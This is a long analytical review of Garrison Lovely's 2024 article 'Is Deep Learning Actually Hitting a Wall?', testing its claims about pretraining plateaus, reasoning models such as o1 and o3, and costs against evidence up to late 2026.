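# Garrison Lovely's 2024 article "Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?" and how its claims held up

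## What the article said and what it was based on

*Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* is an article by Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who covers the AI industry. Lovely published it in the newsletter Obsolete on about 12 November 2024 and reposted it on the forum LessWrong on 13 November. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on examples, underlies ChatGPT and the other systems that had drawn enormous investment since 2022. In the days before the article, two news organisations had reported that the leading AI companies were getting less than they expected from building ever larger models. Lovely asked how far to believe these reports and what they would mean, if true, for the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

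### Pretraining and the scaling laws

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The result is a base model. Post-training is everything developers do to the base model afterwards, including reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

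The case for ever bigger pretraining runs rests on scaling laws. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues reported that a model's error falls predictably as it gets more computing power ("compute"), more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. This error, called the pretraining loss or log-perplexity, is the base model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), loss falls as N^(−0.076) with the number of parameters N, D^(−0.095) with the amount of data D, and C^(−0.050) with compute C, provided the developer allocates the compute well.

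Those are small numbers. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. The laws became influential because they held over many orders of magnitude, so a lab could train small models and use them to predict how a very expensive one would perform. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor to the formula, L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), so that only the part of the loss above L∞ shrinks. It treats the formula as a local empirical model rather than a theorem.

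Kaplan and colleagues advised spending extra compute mainly on larger models, but a later analysis found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was trained on too little text for its size. Extra parameters help little without enough text to train them on, so a lab that runs out of good text cannot get the full benefit of a larger model.

The scaling law therefore predicts diminishing returns, so a new model that is only a little better than the last may be consistent with it. Alternatively, the loss may have stopped falling as fast as the law predicts, or it may have fallen as predicted while the things customers want, such as working code, did not improve with it. Lovely asked why the scaling law might be "starting to break" but quoted no loss figures, and without them an outsider could not tell these cases apart.

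### The report about Orion

Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati reported in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI's GPT models were improving more slowly. Their main example was the model OpenAI called Orion internally and released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

According to the passages Lovely quoted, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in May 2024 to expect a model significantly better than the last flagship. But some employees who used or tested Orion said it improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One employee thought it was better at language tasks but perhaps no better at coding. Orion might also cost more to run.

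OpenAI employees and AI researchers blamed a shortage of good data. Companies were making up for this with synthetic data, text generated by other models, which made the new model resemble the old ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, a summary of the same report, Orion was trained partly on output from GPT-4 and o1, and OpenAI had set up a "Foundations Team" in response to the shortage.

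The Information's reporters opened by writing that the rate of improvement "appears to be slowing down". The Decoder repeated the claim in stronger terms, writing that the model "barely outperforms" GPT-4 and that the field "seems to have hit a ceiling".

The unnamed employees' accounts are decent evidence of disappointment inside OpenAI, particularly since the employees had no obvious reason to run down their own employer's product. The accounts are weaker evidence of a limit on the method, because they were impressions rather than measurements, Altman had set expectations high, and Orion was one model at one company. Earlier GPT generations also set a demanding standard for comparison. A commenter on LessWrong argued that each had used roughly 100 times more training compute than the last and, less visibly, much more compute for each answer. By that reasoning, a model with only the first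 increase should improve about half as much, even if nothing was wrong.

The evidence about other companies was similar. The Decoder relayed a report in The Verge that Google's Gemini 2.0 was falling short of internal targets, and a rumour that Anthropic had halted work on a new version of Opus, its largest model. No lab had published figures to back these claims.

### What Sutskever told Reuters

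The only named source was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, who had left the company earlier in 2024 to found a rival, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining "have plateaued" (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). Lovely called this "a big deal" coming from him, but cautioned that SSI had far less money than its competitors and so stood to benefit from the view that size no longer wins.

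A dozen scientists, researchers and investors told Hu and Tong that the new techniques behind o1 were important, but the account of "delays and disappointing outcomes" in the race to beat GPT-4 came from three unnamed people. The reporters also listed hardware failures, power shortages and the exhaustion of easily accessible data among the troubles of large training runs, though delays caused by hardware failures are little evidence about scaling laws.

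Readers soon noticed that the word "plateaued" was the reporters' paraphrase. In the direct quotation, Sutskever said that "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again" and that "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". Both statements could be true even if pretraining gains had not levelled off. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on LessWrong, wrote that the paraphrase might be justified if Sutskever had told the reporters more than they printed. Otherwise, he argued, the plateau did not follow from Sutskever's words, though it could still be real.

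Lovely replied that this misunderstood how journalists work. When a credible outlet reports that someone told it something, it is attributing the claim to that person, whether or not it quotes them directly. Sutskever had probably talked for at least several minutes, and the printed quotations were a small part of what he said.

Lovely seems right about the convention. Sutskever's later statements also fit. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) records him dating the age of scaling to 2020–2025, give or take a few years, with an age of research to follow. But Nesov's second objection, which does not depend on the wording, is stronger. Sutskever had left OpenAI before it trained its first model on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips then used for the largest runs. A single disappointing run was weak evidence in any case. It would be convincing if several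 labs tried at that scale and failed, but that had not happened by November 2024.

### The June prediction

In June 2024, Lovely had predicted in an online thread that the step to the next generation of language models would not be "nearly as big as the jump from GPT-3/3.5 to 4". The article reprinted the thread's five reasons for this prediction.

Lovely wrote that models had improved only marginally in the year or more since GPT-4. He cited rumours from people in the labs and said that good training data was running out. He also said there might be intrinsic limits to what next-word prediction could achieve, even combined with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. Many popular benchmarks did not measure important abilities, such as reasoning over long periods or acting in the world, so he thought the next models might score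 higher without being much more useful.

The rumours may not be a separate reason, since the November reports also came from people inside the labs and may partly repeat the same talk. The fourth reason had a qualification that turned out to be important to the article: reinforcement learning with self-play, in which a system improves by practising against itself, "may totally work".

Lovely later added a note crediting the phrase in the title to Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, who published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus in March 2022. Lovely also acknowledged that Marcus's April 2024 post, *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, contributed to the June prediction. The note mentions a third piece by Marcus, *CONFIRMED*, which responded to the same Orion report and came out the Saturday before the article.

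### From a pretraining plateau to slower progress

Lovely concluded that "returns to scaling up model pretraining" appeared to be "plateauing", which is a narrower claim than the title's question of whether deep learning in general is hitting a wall. The think tank CFG drew the same distinction in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, its response to the same news, pointing out that pretraining is only one part of how developers make an AI system.

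The possible way forward was o1, which OpenAI had released in preview in September 2024. o1 is a reasoning model, trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. The compute it uses while answering is called test-time compute. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. Lovely thought this approach offered a theoretical path "the rest of the way to automating remote work", but doubted how well exam results would carry over to long tasks, where errors pile up.

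Lovely misread one piece of this evidence. The article describes OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy rising with compute as showing a choice between more pretraining and more test-time compute, but the chart's training axis measured reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave developers another way to use compute, with constraints that OpenAI said "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining". It could in principle improve a model without making every answer longer, which matters because Lovely's worries about cost were mostly about the cost of generating answers.

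Those worries began with the same chart. OpenAI had left the values off the compute axis, so outsiders could not see how much compute a given score required. The compute axis was also logarithmic while the accuracy axis was not, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. OpenAI's AIME results show a similar pattern. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score from 74% to 83%, and reaching 93% took 1,000 attempts ranked by a learned scoring function.

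Lovely quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, to show that cost was an open question inside the company. At a conference in October, Brown had asked whether anyone would really train models costing hundreds of billions of dollars. But Lovely ended the quotation too early. In the transcript on VoiceTube, Brown goes on to call this a reasonable concern that he used to share, and then says he is "more confident than ever that AI will not plateau". He had worried about the cost of training, and his answer was to have models think for longer. His example was a poker program that gained as much from 20 seconds of thought per hand as from a 100,000-fold increase in its size and training. Poker was an unusually good case. Brown also cited a 2021 paper on games, where ten times the thinking helped about as much as ten times the training.

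Lovely had a further reason to care about price. The idea of an intelligence explosion depends on AI researchers being cheap to copy: if a system can do a scientist's work for a few dollars a day, its owners can run millions of them and put them to work on better AI. Lovely now thought it increasingly likely that the first systems capable of advanced research would cost more than the people they replaced, much as cultured meat costs far more than the ordinary kind. o1-preview already cost six times as much as GPT-4o, at $15 per million tokens of input and $60 per million of output. A smarter base model might need fewer steps to solve a problem, but each step would cost more, and Lovely did not claim to know which effect would win. (A comparison with quantum computers fared badly. On another forum a quantum researcher pointed out that the main obstacle there was still technical, and Lovely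 agreed that the analogy was not a great one.)

High costs might have an upside. If the first AI able to automate AI research ran into shortages of chips and power, it would progress more slowly from there. Lovely thought this could be "a lucky break for humanity" because people would be less likely to lose control of it.

The article ends with Lovely saying he would not bet against AI continuing to improve, though more slowly than in the dozen years since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. More money and effort were going in than ever, governments could pay for what companies could not, and the cost of running models had fallen by almost three orders of magnitude in less than two years. That fall complicates the article's argument about cost. If prices kept falling at a similar rate, a system too expensive to use one year could be affordable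 soon afterwards. Lovely's comparison with cultured meat allows for this with the words "at least at first". Lovely corrected parts of the argument within two months, after OpenAI announced its next reasoning model, o3.

The article's main claims that later events can test are these:

1. Returns to scaling up pretraining are levelling off, and the next generation of models will improve on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.
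2. A shortage of high-quality data is one of the main causes.
3. Reasoning models such as o1 offer a way to keep improving AI even if pretraining has plateaued.
4. Cost may block that way forward, because each further gain takes a multiple of the compute, and the first AI systems able to do advanced research will probably cost more than human researchers.
5. AI will keep improving, but more slowly than it did between 2012 and 2024.
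6. If deep learning really is hitting a wall, investment in AI companies will collapse, sceptics will feel vindicated, governments will have less appetite for regulation, and forecasts of AGI will move later.

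## Whether larger pretraining runs stopped paying off

People who said in late 2024 that pretraining had "plateaued" could have meant that the scaling law had broken, or that lower loss no longer made models more useful. It was also possible that larger runs worked about as well as ever but labs had found a better use for the compute. In that case, labs would stop enlarging their runs for business reasons, and outsiders would see much the same slowdown.

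### What ten times the compute should buy

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.050. At that rate, 100 times the compute cuts the loss by about 21%, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, OpenAI had historically used around 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025). GPT-4.5, the model Lovely knew as Orion, used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which is half a generation's increase on a logarithmic scale.

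So anyone who expected GPT-4.5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 was expecting a 21% cut from a run that should produce an 11% cut. Lovely's prediction of a smaller jump could come true even if the returns to pretraining hadn't changed.

### GPT-4.5 as released

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI reported that it scored 38% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, compared with 31% for GPT-4o and 61% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. GPT-4.5 did best of the three on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, answering about 62% correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o and 15% for o3-mini.

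That is close to what the employee quoted in The Information had expected, a model better with language but not much better at coding. A bigger run would plausibly help most with facts, because a larger network can store more information from its training data. But customers were paying for coding, and a much smaller model was far better at it. GPT-4.5 also cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew it from its API within five months.

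Fortune reported that OpenAI originally meant this model to be GPT-5, and Epoch AI thinks that is likely. If so, OpenAI decided the model did not deserve the name, which is good evidence that the company was disappointed. But it may have been hoping for a full generation's improvement from half a generation's compute.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT to use less than its predecessor. The drop could be read as a sign that OpenAI was giving up on scale.

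Epoch AI's explanation is mostly about cost. Until about September 2024, labs typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, so tripling post-training would add $4 million, while tripling pretraining would add $400 million. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods would let a lab get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

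This does not explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's answer is that reinforcement learning on a very large model requires many experiments, as well as training tasks that someone has to design and collect. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one.

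OpenAI does not publish its training compute, so all of this is inferred from outside the company, though it fits OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the total grew even as the final training run apparently shrank.

Post-training could not remain a small share of training compute for long. One estimate has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap with pretraining in eight months. After that, tripling post-training would take as much additional compute as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of text or training tasks prevented it.

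Lovely's prediction of a smaller jump was right if the next generation is GPT-4.5. If it is GPT-5, the prediction was too pessimistic about what the next flagship could do, since OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, more than twice GPT-4o's score. But most of that gain seems to have come from reinforcement learning, a possibility Lovely had explicitly left open, so the prediction still holds up for base models.

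### Sutskever a year later

Sutskever, the only named source for the plateau, said in a December 2024 talk that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute was growing while the stock of human text was not. In the November 2025 interview, he said that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform the models. He later posted that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

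That is quite different from "plateaued". By late 2025, at least, Sutskever believed that larger runs still helped but did not lead to the systems he wanted, ones that generalise from experience as well as people do. A lab could agree with him and still have good reason to build a bigger model.

### The loss figures of 2026

Nobody outside the labs could check any of this against the loss until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most of the methods developers use harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. He wanted labs to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety limits, and decided this was worth giving competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

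The figures cover 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had held out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in the text. A loss of 0.904 therefore means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%.

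Some of the values appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply to Pachocki. The report also gives the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
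| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased OpenAI model, November 2026 | 0.732 | no score |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. From 2022 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster, a figure that excludes the unreleased model. At those rates, the loss fell more in the nine months to November 2026 than in the three years before the break.

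The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's base models, except for GPT-4.5, barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came nearly three years later. That span covers the whole period Lovely was writing about, so the employees who talked to The Information in 2024 were describing a real slowdown in OpenAI's pretraining progress, though this doesn't explain what caused it.

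GPT-4.5 is the best clue because it is the only model from those years that OpenAI made much bigger. Loss fell by 0.028, or about 3%, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, using GPT-4o as a stand-in for GPT-4 because their losses were similar. The scaling law with an exponent of 0.05 predicts a fall of 11%, so at first glance the result looks bad for scaling.

Kaplan and colleagues measured their exponent on ordinary text in 2020, and there is no reason for it to carry over exactly to OpenAI's code. Code also has its own floor below which the loss cannot fall, because nobody can predict every variable name a programmer will choose. Outsiders don't know the floor for this code, but if it were about 0.65, an 11% cut in the rest of the loss would give exactly the step OpenAI measured. GPT-4 also split text into tokens differently from GPT-4o, and thezvi notes that the chart may not correct for this. OpenAI's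 numbers rule out the simplest version of the plateau, in which a bigger run didn't reduce the loss at all, but they can't establish whether GPT-4.5 improved as much as it should have.

### Better loss without bigger runs

Raschka takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing, but adds that he would love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That matters because Lovely's claim was about what a lab gets for more compute. A chart of loss by date combines the effect of larger runs with the effects of other changes, such as those in data, network design and training methods. Loss could fall quickly because of those other changes, even if adding compute without changing anything else had become nearly useless.

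Kaplan was first author on the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, shows the loss curve for the company's Claude models. On the same day Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often much less. 机器之心 reports that these included models that advanced the frontier. Outsiders commonly put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10^26. If those estimates are right, Anthropic was building far better models in 2026 with less than half the compute of GPT-4.5. Kaplan attributes this mainly to progress in algorithms.

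The Anthropic curve also bends less than OpenAI's. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes are comparable. By the figures in 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. An unreleased model then reached 0.225 in November, roughly twice that pace. Much of the speed-up disappears if only released models are counted, because the lowest loss among them is 0.237, for Fable 5.2.

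A sevenfold acceleration at one company and perhaps a doubling at the other suggest that something particular happened at OpenAI. The LessWrong user gw offers a fairly mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model internally named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research all at once, and then used computing power that had been growing all along. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

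gw's account seems plausible, and its timing fits the break that Cotra and Denain found, but gw admits it is a reconstruction from public remarks. It also differs from Epoch AI's account, which says OpenAI chose not to make bigger runs, while gw says it tried and failed. Both may be true of different months. Neither account describes a lab successfully completing a much larger run and finding that the loss did not fall.

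Lovely and the OpenAI employees had blamed a shortage of good data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested something close to this by training small models on every pairing of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since loss isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different text. Better data cut the compute needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better models and training methods.

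So data was still improving during the years when labs were supposedly running out of it, because people got better at gathering and filtering it. But the largest runs in the study used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, and training at that scale takes so little text that there could never be a shortage. The experiment shows that data quality matters a great deal, but it doesn't show whether the biggest labs had enough text in 2024. A real shortage would help explain why OpenAI's loss hardly moved for so long, but so would Epoch AI's economic argument or gw's account of failed runs.

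### Whether lower loss still means a better model

The capability scores in the table bear on the other version of the plateau, in which loss keeps falling but the models stop becoming more useful. GPT-4.5 scored ten points above GPT-4o, so the bigger run did buy some general ability. o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Reinforcement learning had simply done more, which is what Epoch AI's price argument would lead one to expect. (The comparison is rough, because GPT-4.5 also had some post-training of its own.)

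Kaplan uses these numbers to argue against Pachocki's proposal, since a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. He still calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength. In his view, it tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, and post-training determines how far above that bound the model ends up.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two contributions. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each model's capability score from its release date and its base model's loss. With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. By this estimate, a little under half of the progress came with better base models, even in the period when reinforcement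 learning got most of the attention. The share of progress that came without any improvement in loss could be anywhere from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading closed models.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's chart might be an artefact of the test, which was made of code, since newer models train on more code and would do better on it. Ivanov measured loss on web text and other material as well as code, and his result hardly changed. That makes Ord's explanation less likely, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

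METR found no acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index comparable to the sevenfold acceleration in loss, though some effect on capabilities would be expected if lower loss makes models better. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have since suggested that models differ in how well they use longer answers, which might explain the gap. They offer this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports. Another possibility is that each further reduction in loss now improves ability less than it used to, which would be a kind of plateau, though much milder than the one the press described in 2024.

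### The experiment Nesov was waiting for

Nesov argued in November 2024 that the evidence for a plateau would be convincing if several labs tried pretraining at the scale of 100,000 H100s and failed. Few labs did much scaling of any kind in the following year. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth were exceptions, and Behemoth did not clearly beat the best models from Meta's rivals.

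A sceptic could fairly count these two disappointing runs as evidence. But GPT-4.5 did improve on its predecessor in both loss and ability, and it failed because reasoning models were better and cheaper. Behemoth's results are as much evidence about Meta's methods as about scale. In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models fell further in a few months than it had since GPT-3.5. Larger runs probably helped, though OpenAI has not given their size.

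Nesov was right that the evidence was not yet available when Lovely wrote. Later evidence counts against a hard limit on pretraining. It is much weaker evidence about how much models improve with additional compute, because no leading lab has published the loss of a series of large models that differ only in compute.

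## Whether reasoning models got past the limit, and what they cost

Lovely thought reasoning models could keep AI improving after pretraining plateaued, unless they also plateaued or cost too much to use. Less than six weeks after the article, OpenAI announced its next reasoning model, o3, which gave early evidence on both points.

### How o1-style training works

OpenAI has not published its full method, but the outline is fairly clear from its own remarks and from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a comparable model called R1. Developers give a pretrained model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with a numerical answer or programming tasks with automated tests. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. OpenAI reports that after many thousands of rounds,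 the model gets better at catching its own mistakes, splitting hard steps into easier ones and dropping an approach that isn't working.

Letting a model run longer doesn't change its parameters. A developer can let the model write more, or have it attempt a problem many times and take the most common answer. Models without reasoning training gain less from writing more, because their mistakes accumulate. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared two Anthropic models that probably share a base model, only one of which had reasoning training. At the same answer length, the trained model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of chains of reasoning about 30 times longer.

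Ord's result makes Lovely's worry about cost more serious, because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning chains every time someone asks a question.

### o3 as announced and as released

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. The most surprising result was on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished, very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI had introduced the month before. Earlier models had solved about 2%, and OpenAI said o3 solved 25%. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told The Obsolete Newsletter that he had expected this to take more than a year.

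o3 also scored 88% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which o1 had scored about 78% and human experts about 70%. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software bugs, it scored 72%, when the best score at the start of that month had been 55%.

The other headline result came from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver has to infer a rule from a few worked examples and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored 5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. François Chollet, who created the benchmark and had doubted that scaling would solve it, wrote that no amount of extra compute would have got these results from GPT-4. However, OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles,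 and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

The o3 that OpenAI released to customers in April 2025 was a different model. OpenAI had tuned it for products and gave it less compute per answer. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one. On the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. It scored less than 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor.

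Epoch AI ran the released model on FrontierMath and got about 10%. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to a TechCrunch report carried by BusinessGhana.

So the December figures greatly overstated the performance of the model people could soon buy. The released o3 still scored about five times higher than earlier models on FrontierMath and ten times higher than GPT-4o on ARC-AGI. The shortfall also partly supports Lovely's point about cost, since OpenAI could evidently produce better answers than it was prepared to sell.

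### FrontierMath from 2% to 94%

Another reason to be wary of the 25% is that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, which few people knew when it announced the score. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before the announcement. Epoch AI kept a separate set private, but OpenAI's promise not to train on the rest was only verbal.

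Later scores make this matter less. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecaster expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 40.7%. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest problems, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, did not commission the benchmark. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 94% by September. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted in 2024 that the hardest problems would resist AI for "several years at least".

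The 94% isn't strictly comparable with the original 2%. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, and every model's score went up, though the rankings hardly changed. The older scores therefore understate what the models could do. Reasoning training also isn't the only cause of the increase, because the base models improved a great deal in 2026.

Epoch AI has since moved to unsolved problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) describes a set of 68, all open as of August 2026, which an AI system must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. Without a fixed budget, a lab can raise its score by spending more on each problem, as OpenAI did with o3 on ARC-AGI.

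### What Lovely took back

On the day OpenAI announced o3, Lovely wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter that it was hard to look at the results of o1 and o3 "and say that AI progress is slowing down". He was clearly retreating from the article, which had expected progress to continue more slowly. He now thought progress might be faster than ever on some kinds of problem while other areas stagnated.

Lovely (2025) developed this idea in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, an essay for TIME, arguing that most people don't do graduate-level science, so they had no way to notice that models had got much better at it. The next day, in the Obsolete newsletter *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, he quoted his June 2024 claim that models had improved only marginally since GPT-4 and added, "But I now think I was wrong."

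The June claim was doubtful even when he made it. The TIME essay says that in June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on the hardest PhD-level science questions. GPT-4o, which came out a month before Lovely's June thread, got 51% of them right in OpenAI's tests, roughly twice what guessing would score. In the essay, he still allows for the rest of his prediction, that the hidden gains might add up to less than the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and that there might never be another jump that big.

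Both pieces originally cited a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which reported that materials scientists with AI tools discovered 44% more materials. MIT later said that the paper "should be withdrawn from public discourse". Lovely added a note to the newsletter in May 2025, and TIME eventually removed the reference. The paper was the essay's only evidence that AI was already speeding up the natural sciences, though the case that models were improving did not depend on it. TIME kept the sentence saying that such evidence exists but now cites none for it.

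### The argument from the logarithmic axis

Lovely's argument about cost started from the logarithmic axis on OpenAI's chart for o1. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a score, going from 60% to 90% takes three tenfold increases, or 1,000 times as much compute. A reader commented under the Obsolete article that the same chart would show "massive plateauing" on an ordinary axis.

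The gains actually took less compute than that. Ord estimates, from a later version of the chart with numbers on the axis, that o1's score on the AIME mathematics exam rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the test-time compute. That is 30 points for each tenfold increase, so going from 60% to 90% would take ten times the compute if the trend followed a straight line. It would probably take somewhat more in practice, because scores flatten out as they approach 100%.

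A bigger problem is that gains from pretraining follow the same curve, so a chart of the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would also look like a plateau on a linear axis. Labs kept multiplying the compute anyway, because the results were worth it and compute kept getting cheaper. The comparison isn't perfect, since a lab can spread the cost of pretraining over all its users, but it does show that a method isn't at a dead end just because its gains are plotted on a logarithmic axis.

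The chart also can't show how prices change. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post, puts the fall in prices at about tenfold a year, slower than the fall Lovely cited. Even at that rate, an answer that costs 1,000 times too much would become affordable in three years.

ARC-AGI is a good benchmark for comparing reasoning models' progress with their cost because ARC Prize records the cost of each result. The later figures here come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), which surveys work on the benchmark up to February 2026.

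| System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts (December 2024) | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts (December 2024) | 75.7% | $26 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (about a year later) | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (by February 2026) | 93.0% | $1.88 |

Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost fell 390-fold in a year, but warn that much of the drop came from making fewer attempts at each puzzle. The six-attempt run is a fairer starting point. From that run to Opus 4.6, the cost fell about 14-fold in 14 months, while the score rose by 17 points.

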